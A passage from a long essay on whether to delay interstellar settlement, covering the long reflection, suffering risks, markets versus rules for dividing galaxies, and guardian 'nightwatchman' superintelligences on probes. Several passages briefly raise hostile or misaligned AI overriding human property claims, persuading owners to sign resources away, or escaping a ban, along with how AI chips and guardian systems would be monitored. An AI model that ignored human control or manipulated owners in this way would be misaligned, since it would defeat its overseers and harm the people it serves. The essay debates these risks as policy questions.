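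The assumption that leaving removes all the risk greatly overstates the benefit of leaving. Gottlieb, following Ord, points out that settlements protect humanity only against disasters that don't strike everywhere. Hostile AI would probably reach every settlement. A rule delaying departures for other stars would still allow towns on Mars or in the asteroid belt, which could survive an asteroid strike on Earth. Waiting therefore adds only the risk that settlements around other stars would remove and settlements around the Sun would not. If that is a tenth of the total, a 10,000-year wait must bring an improvement of about 1% to be worthwhile.

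### The Long Reflection and Hanson's objection

People who favour waiting disagree about how long it should last, with suggestions ranging from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of the early descriptions. MacAskill, who coined the term "long reflection", imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, after humanity had reduced extinction risk to almost zero. In another interview he suggested a million years. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in its research agenda. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), guesses at centuries or more, and longer for a decision about settling other galaxies.

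In his version of the long reflection, Ord expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. Before each irreversible step, people would need enough confidence in the general direction, but they would not have to finish moral philosophy. Both he and MacAskill make safety a precondition, and the longest proposals could not work without it. To keep the total risk over a million years below 1%, humanity would have to hold extinction risk to about one in a million per century.

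The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that are extraordinarily hard to undo. English became a world language and cities were built around cars this way, without anyone choosing either outcome. To prevent such changes for centuries, some authority would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

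He also doubts that the long reflection would end, and if it didn't, it would cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker questioned whether humanity could eliminate the major risks before making any consequential decisions, or sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment.

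One reply is that a pause could cover departures and little else. Hanson allows that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a temporary rule on interstellar launches fits that description fairly well. It would leave families, languages, religions and most of the economy free to change, including in ways that are hard to reverse, so a bad ideology or a dictatorship could still become entrenched on Earth during the pause. A narrow pause avoids most of Hanson's objection because it is much less ambitious than the Long Reflection. His worry about how a pause would end still applies, particularly if many governments have to agree before anyone may leave.

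Another reply is that AI could shorten the time this thinking takes. *For A Deep Reflection*, a post on the Substack blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, argues that AI might eventually drive more progress on these questions in a few years than people could make in a thousand. Christiano likewise expects an "absurdly long subjective time" before anyone leaves the solar system, because minds running on computers could think much faster than probes can travel. If biological humans have to take part, he imagines ten years or more, perhaps a generation.

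This reply is the most useful because it moves the proposal from the bottom of the table to the top, but it depends on how much of the thinking people are willing to hand over to AI. MacAskill would let AI systems produce arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, but leave the verdicts to people, at least at first. He considers it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then act on it. People would therefore have to read and argue at human speed. Ten years might be long enough to correct obvious mistakes but not to change what a generation cares about.

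Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who could agree to stop competing while they work out what they want. That would be hard, because they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. They could instead leave the competing to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob would think in the meantime, and later tell their AIs what to do with whatever the AIs had won.

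Civilization could launch probes first and decide later what they should build. A radio message sent 1,000 years after a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would overtake it about 99,000 light years from home. The Andromeda galaxy is much farther away than that, so intergalactic probes could receive the results of a thousand-year debate long before they arrived. Probes sent to nearby stars would arrive before their instructions and have to wait. The scheme works only if the probes reliably build nothing until they receive instructions, and anyone launching probes who was already sure of their own values would have no reason to design them that way. It also wouldn't make the initial division of the stars fair.

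### Would the values be better or only different?

*For A Deep Reflection* uses history to argue for waiting. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and settlers sixty years ago would have taken segregation with them. Settlers today might take factory farming. MacAskill makes a similar point about Aristotle, who thought harder about ethics than almost anyone in his time and still defended slavery.

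These examples show that confident people make terrible moral errors, but they are weaker evidence that time corrects those errors. We judge the past by our present values, so almost any history that produced those values would look like progress to us. A society that had drifted into cruelty would also think it was right to abandon its ancestors' scruples.

MacAskill has suggested that if many well-informed people with plenty of time converge on the same view, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct. If they don't converge, he would be more doubtful that a correct answer exists. But people also converge because they copy one another or fear the consequences of dissent. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if groups had reached it separately, which is a reason to keep several societies thinking independently during any pause.

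Even if there is no objective moral truth, reflection could improve people's decisions by their own standards. Someone who buys factory-farmed meat and then learns how the animals live may change their mind about buying it without changing their basic values. Someone who learns that two groups want different things may find a division that suits both. These gains seem much more likely than a final theory of ethics, and they don't obviously take millennia.

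Some critics think a pause would make people worse at thinking. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up. Beliefs also work partly as signals, so without competition they may drift as fashions do. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum post, adds that commerce and engineering reward people for being right about the world, and that the habits this builds carry over into moral argument. Its author contrasts businesses, which lose money when they misjudge reality, with universities, where colleagues' opinions matter more. If growth stopped, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral argument to do so. The author concludes that reflection should accompany expansion.

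Christiano shares part of this concern. He calls competition an important sanity check and finds losing it scary, but he sees little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Many beliefs have also helped societies succeed in war and commerce for reasons other than being true. For example, empires often prospered by enslaving their neighbours.

The stagnation argument applies more strongly to a long pause on departures than to a short one. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. If industry doubled every two and a half years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sketch of an industrial explosion, that would take only 110 years. A pause of a decade or two would leave enormous room for growth at home, but a pause that lasted through a century or more of explosive growth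 might create the zero-sum politics that the critics fear.

A long pause could also undermine its own experiments. The stagnation post quotes MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, in which he proposes fairly free migration during the reflection, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He also raises the possibility of laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. If the best country reached its limit, it would have to turn newcomers away, and migration would no longer provide evidence about the places people most wanted to live.

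Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of all potential value by deliberating badly, for instance by adopting a bad idea and telling their AIs to lock it in. Christiano guesses that 10% would be lost to avoidable failures and another 10% to harder ones. These are guesses, but if waiting recovered even a tenth of Christiano's avoidable loss, it would gain one percentage point of potential value. By the table's assumptions, that would easily justify a delay of a century, but only barely one of a thousand years. A delay of 10,000 years would be justified only if the gain were much larger or the world much safer.

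### If expansion multiplies suffering

All of this assumes that settling the stars would be good on balance. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts it. He thinks it is far from clear that human values would guide an expansion from Earth, and he expects that even if they did, the expansion would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that humans or misaligned AI could cause suffering on a cosmic scale by colonizing space, and criticizes the usual framing of the future as a choice between extinction and utopia. Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, is less worried about small colonies. He thinks the main danger is the technological capacity to create huge amounts of suffering, and that large-scale expansion could add to this danger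 by bringing many more sentient beings into existence.

For someone who thinks expansion is bad on balance, delay has little value in itself. By Bostrom's arithmetic, each year of waiting would prevent only about a billionth of the harm. A civilization that leaves in 3026 would cause nearly as much suffering as one that leaves in 2126 with the same values and technology. A later start also would not resolve the fear of wars between settlements, which Torres and Deudney emphasize.

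Delay could still help by giving people time to agree on safeguards. In *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that extreme suffering is more likely when technological power quickly outgrows moral development. Tomasik's main argument for cooperation is that many people care deeply about spreading into space. He thinks those who want to reduce suffering should let them go in exchange for stronger protections. These might include limits on creating minds that can suffer. Settlers would have most reason to accept such limits before leaving, while they still needed other people's consent.

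Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, argues against relying on later reflection alone. Some people want humanity to survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space at all. Gloor thinks this plan works only where it is least needed, because if careful, compassionate people control the future, they will already have prevented most of the terrible outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people are in control. This favours binding rules and immediate work on specific dangers over a period of open-ended debate.

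Gottlieb argues that optimists would have to show that they expect more happiness for each unit of suffering than they think it takes to outweigh that suffering. To find how much it takes, he borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus, in which 100 people in a new world suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. Someone who would create this world only if the utopia had at least 10,000 inhabitants gives one person's extreme suffering a hundred times the weight of one inhabitant's happiness. That person should favour settlement only if they expect the future's ratio of happiness to suffering to be more than 100 to 1.

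Gottlieb expects a fairly good ratio because people cause much of today's suffering as a by-product of getting something else. Most people who eat factory-farmed chicken want the taste and would happily do without the cruelty. Lab-grown meat could give them the taste, and settlers would have an extra reason to develop it, since raising chickens in a space colony is impractical. If pressed, he would say we should colonize space, although he isn't especially confident.

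The argument is sound for chickens but weaker for the digital minds that might replace them. Animal farming became cruel because cruel methods cost less, and digital minds may be far cheaper to create than animals. If settlers found that suffering minds worked harder or learned faster, the same pursuit of efficiency could cause a new kind of suffering on a much larger scale. Whether technology removes suffering depends on whether anyone is required to take that suffering into account.

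Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give people worried about suffering two more reasons not to oppose expansion outright. If humanity disappears, aliens, a later species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might colonize space and do worse. The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. These are reasons against extinction or never settling space, but they don't give us much reason to hurry, because waiting a few decades would hardly change what aliens do or how much help distant beings receive.

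Optimists, who expect settlement to produce mostly good lives, and pessimists, who expect it to produce mostly suffering, could both support a short pause to negotiate safeguards. If the negotiations failed, the optimists would want departures to begin once waiting became riskier than leaving with disagreements unresolved, while the pessimists would prefer to keep the ban.

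## Free expansion or enforced rules

Many of the people most eager to settle space don't want anyone to have the power to stop a launch. They had reasons to go long before advanced AI made the question urgent, but most of those reasons apply to settlement within the solar system.

### What the advocates want space for

The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in *The High Frontier* (1976) that people live in huge rotating habitats built from lunar and asteroid rock and powered by sunlight. He was answering the fear, common in the 1970s, that growth would soon exhaust the Earth. By his estimate, the asteroids hold enough material for habitats with thousands of times the Earth's land area, so people could expand that much without settling another star system.

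In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Elon Musk argues that some disaster will eventually wipe people out if they stay on Earth, so he wants a self-sustaining city of about a million people on Mars. The clearest natural reason to go on to other stars is that the Sun is ageing, which gives people roughly a billion years to leave Earth.

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer, values the frontier itself. In *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994), he draws on the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued that open land in the West had made Americans democratic and inventive. Zubrin expects a labour shortage on Mars to lead settlers to invent machines, and he thinks people with somewhere to go are harder to oppress. *Entering Space* (1999) extends his programme to other stars. Because a frontier eventually fills up, his reasoning supports opening new ones indefinitely.

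Historians dispute Turner's account, and American settlers took slavery west as well as elections. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist, has warned that rulers who control a settlement's air supply would find it easy to tyrannize its residents. Even if Zubrin is right, a rule on interstellar departures would leave the rest of the solar system open to settlers.

People who want to escape existing governments have a stronger reason to object. The investor Peter Thiel has written that outer space offers a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics", which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites as an example of the libertarian vision. People with this goal want to settle far away because governments could still reach a habitat in the asteroid belt, and needing a licence to depart would defeat the purpose.

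Accelerationists often measure progress by energy use. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations into those that use roughly the energy available to a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of 0.73. Raising K by 1 takes ten billion times as much power.

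Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon and others started in 2022, aims to climb this scale. Its founders think physics favours civilizations that capture and use more energy. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls for a thousandfold increase in energy use. The movement and Andreessen both distrust central control, and Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no planner can gather the knowledge that markets use.

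Energy use is a poor measure of whether a civilization is worth having, since a galaxy-wide tyranny would also be Type III. A civilization could also reach Type II without sending anything to another star, so a rule on departures would block only the step to Type III. Accelerationists therefore have much more reason to fear the authority that enforces the rule than the delay.

### Would markets undo an unequal start?

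In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the most thorough recent defence of free expansion. They argue that markets under democratic government should run the far future, including the settlement of space. They doubt that "seizers keepers", where whoever takes a resource first owns it, would permanently determine who benefits from the stars. Marx expected early industrial wealth to lead to crisis, but he didn't foresee how trade, invention and the welfare state would spread that wealth. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and an owner who hoards encourages others to invent substitutes. A democracy can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

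Goldstein and Salib think common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and that dividing the stars into billions of equal shares would let small holders obstruct large projects. They prefer clear, private, medium-sized holdings, even if whoever arrives first gets them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that trade between the owners of galaxies might stop. Suppose two owners each want as much of the universe as possible, value the last galaxy as much as the first, and don't mind when they get it. One can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it, so neither has a reason to swap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still specialize. If one is better at propulsion and the other at turning matter into computers, both can get more from their holdings by exchanging designs.

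That reply explains why trade would continue, but not why ownership of the stars would change. Both owners could grow richer while keeping every galaxy they started with. Standard Oil is also an awkward example, because American courts had the power to break the company up in 1911, while a court on Earth could do little to the owner of a distant star. Even then, Rockefeller kept shares in the resulting companies and came out richer.

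Their argument is weakest on harm to outsiders. They say harms almost never affect everyone everywhere, and give car crashes as a typical local harm. But carbon dioxide already affects a whole planet, and if physics permits them, some of the disasters Stone fears would affect a whole galaxy and leave no one alive to sue.

Free expansion might not be decentralized either. If Starship gives the United States nearly all of the world's launch capacity, a possibility Forethought has discussed, then without international rules one company and one government would decide who goes.

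### What a free race would select for

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson asked how settlers would behave at the frontier if nobody controlled them, and answered without having to guess what they wanted. In his model, colonists arrive at an "oasis" (a place with usable resources), build up for a while, and then launch "seeds" at other oases. Groups that linger, or use their resources for something else, find the next oases already taken. After many rounds, the people at the frontier are mostly descendants of those who moved on soonest and put the most resources into spreading.

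Suppose two groups travel between stars ten light years apart at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group enjoys each new system for a century before launching again. The other puts everything into new probes and leaves after ten years. The second group's frontier advances four times as fast, so in open space it would cover 64 times the volume in the same time, without anyone having to be persuaded that haste was good.

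A commons is a resource that anyone may take from, and Hanson's title refers to what happens when each group takes what it can before others do. If a faster probe can claim the next star first, settlers have a reason to burn more of their current star's resources to launch it. Hanson is predicting what selection would favour, not recommending it. The usual remedies are ownership and regulation, and either would need an enforcer at the frontier.

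It is unclear how much the race would waste. Forethought questions whether settlers could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to spend it on acceleration. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest the loss could be small, since their fusion probes need only six hours of a Dyson swarm's output and a star shines for billions of years. The waste would become serious only if settlers competed in ways that used far more energy.

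Carl Shulman replied to the more pessimistic reading of such races in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He argued that a group that cares about happiness has the same reason as any other to expand first, because expansion gives it more resources to use later. It can race as hard as its rivals and create good lives once it has secured its territory. Doing some good along the way might take only a tiny share of its resources.

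In Sandberg's racing model, a group that spends a quarter of its resources on building probes and the rest on accelerating them can send them at about 96.8% of light speed. If it first sets aside 1% of its resources for good lives and builds the same mass of probes, they arrive about 26 days later over 100 light years. That delay is small, but an otherwise identical rival that set nothing aside would arrive first and win every star. Shulman's reply is therefore strongest when the group postpones all its good works.

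Postponement works only if the settlers still hold their founders' values when the race ends, which might require sending exact copies. Even if people with good values win, they get only what is left after the race. Shulman gives a reason not to assume that the worst values would win a free race, but he gives no reason to think the race itself would be harmless.

### Sharing out the galaxies in advance

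The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed dividing the stars before anyone races for them. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend, rather than predict, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposals for space are in an epilogue and a supplement, which the group lists under speculative analysis. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept auctions of galaxies out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find them too strange.

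According to one critic, people would receive claims to space resources that they could sell for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also suggests releasing 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. The epilogue would reserve 10% for people who had behaved altruistically. Participants in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* describe rules against slavery and torture that would apply everywhere.

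Opening star systems to settlement in stages would leave some decisions to later generations and let them avoid mistakes made in earlier rounds. It would also give early claimants a reason to tamper with later rounds, so the rules would have to stay in force for a thousand years.

The wider plan offers some evidence on whether rivals could enforce a delay. Inspectors from both countries would monitor AI chips, and Alexander reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing ones. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Both countries would also confine AI-driven industry to heavily monitored special zones. Interstellar probes would probably need such industry, so the same inspectors could watch for launchers.

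But Alexander doesn't expect the agreement to last indefinitely. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before expiring, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He therefore wants the signatories to get what they need within a decade or two. These precedents are a better guide to how long states could maintain a ban on departures than the 10,000 years some philosophers have suggested.

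He also tells accelerationists that a careful path could still be much faster than the future they ask for. They hope for double-digit economic growth in the 2030s, and he says the plan would bring triple-digit growth. That is plausible only if powerful AI is close, but if it isn't, nobody will be launching interstellar probes soon either.

### Who would end up owning them?

Tradable claims could lead to permanent inequality. The accessible universe contains about 20 billion times as much matter as the Milky Way, so dividing it equally among eight billion people would give each 2.5 galaxies' worth. If buyers valued all of it at roughly $500 trillion, the value of everything people own today, each share would cost about $62,500. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion doubts that Earth has enough money to buy out more than a small minority of people.

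If the price fell far enough, however, poor people might sell their shares for very little. Russians received vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, and many sold them cheaply before a few buyers gained control of much of the country's industry. The stakes would be higher with galaxies, because a digital mind needs energy to keep running, and someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. One critic therefore wants to ban the sale of these shares, or to distribute only the space within 1,000 light years now. A ban would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also create the fragmented ownership that Goldstein and Salib warn against. Later rounds would also need rules to stop people from copying themselves to gain extra shares.

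An enforceable division would also protect autocrats. If China's government controlled a share proportional to its population, about a sixth, a dictator could rule an enormous number of future people, and a treaty would bar every other country from interfering. Universal prohibitions would limit this, but someone has to define them. The supplement says, in a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum discussion, that defining slavery and torture "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A commenter asks why negotiators wouldn't then use the same AI to work out the rest of ethics before signing. One of the plan's writers replies that relying on AI for such questions is basically right, and that the scenario gives concrete answers partly for illustration.

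Other participants worry about handing large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. A defender of the plan answers that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than wars over religion, and would be surprised if settlers kept the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. But believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. A right to leave would help people in such a settlement if someone could enforce it and they still wanted to go.

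All of this assumes that claims made before superintelligence would still count afterwards. *Dos Capital* points out that talk of owning galaxies tacitly assumes others will respect private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale. Simon Lermen thinks they won't, because property depends on the power to defend it (*On Owning Galaxies*, 2026). The Aztecs' wealth, for example, didn't protect them from the Spanish. A superintelligence could ignore human title deeds or persuade the owners to sign everything away. Even a benevolent one would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

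Alexander agreed in the comments that nobody would get anything if AI turned against people. But if AI followed its developers' specifications, as companies intend, it would obey national law and help existing institutions adapt, and money could keep its value. Lermen's objection counts against a delay as much as a division, because an AI that ignored title deeds would also ignore a ban on launches. If people do keep control of AI, property may well survive, since the people in control will mostly be property owners.

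### A guard on every probe

Rules for other star systems also need an enforcer there. The AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing that every settling probe could carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence, and Forethought develops the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people and property but does little else.

The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the settlement. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or doing anything that might destroy the wider universe. It would block any outgoing probe that broke rules against wasteful racing or didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves. The system could also enforce contracts between stars and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

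Enforcement would have to be local because distant punishment would come too late. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer that another respond. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda agree to use some of their resources for each other's purposes. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the agreement for two million years before he learns of it. Messages between stars would take years, and Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months.

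Governments may have their own reason to support a rule like this. A government that sends settlers to another star loses direct control of them and of whatever they build, so it might prefer missions that bring resources home. That preference would make restraint a little easier to negotiate, although a government that fears a rival's settlers may still want to get there first.

Forethought thinks launches might have to wait until people have agreed on the nightwatchman's design and rules. Waiting until technology is close to its physical limits would also help designers know which dangers to guard against. Sending the nightwatchmen after the probes would be unwise, because settlers might outrun or overpower the nightwatchmen. Forethought would in principle exempt slow probes and those that can't replicate, but doesn't know exactly where the danger begins. A delay to settle these rules has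 a clearer purpose and end point than a delay for open-ended moral reflection.

Forethought describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems, or at least 10¹⁵ systems in all. Designers would have to keep the chance of failure in each system below one in a quadrillion to expect fewer than one failure in total. Redundant hardware, error correction and mathematical proofs about software might help, but a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

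If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single flaw could endanger every colony. Using different designs avoids this but creates more chances for one to fail. If each of ten designs independently had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The added risk would be worth taking if the damage stayed local, but far too dangerous if a single rogue system could destroy the rest.

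Forethought also concedes that the scheme is itself a form of lock-in. A strict code that is hard to change could prevent moral progress, but dangerous people could rewrite one that is easy to change. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but the expansion of the universe would eventually put distant settlements out of contact. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Disasters could not then spread between galaxies, but the nightwatchmen would no longer prevent extreme suffering within each one.

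Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with that power, since tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. Parrack long opposed strong space governance for similar reasons, but has started to consider it. He now thinks preventing catastrophe matters more than he had realized, even if territory is easy to defend. He also thinks people might lock in definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that later generations could amend.

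The nightwatchman scheme would still need somebody in the solar system with the power to inspect every fast probe and stop those without an approved guard, so rivals would have to trust the inspectors before they could rely on the machines. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Nobody can give those guarantees today, and until somebody can, requiring every settling probe to carry a nightwatchman would in practice ban settling probes.
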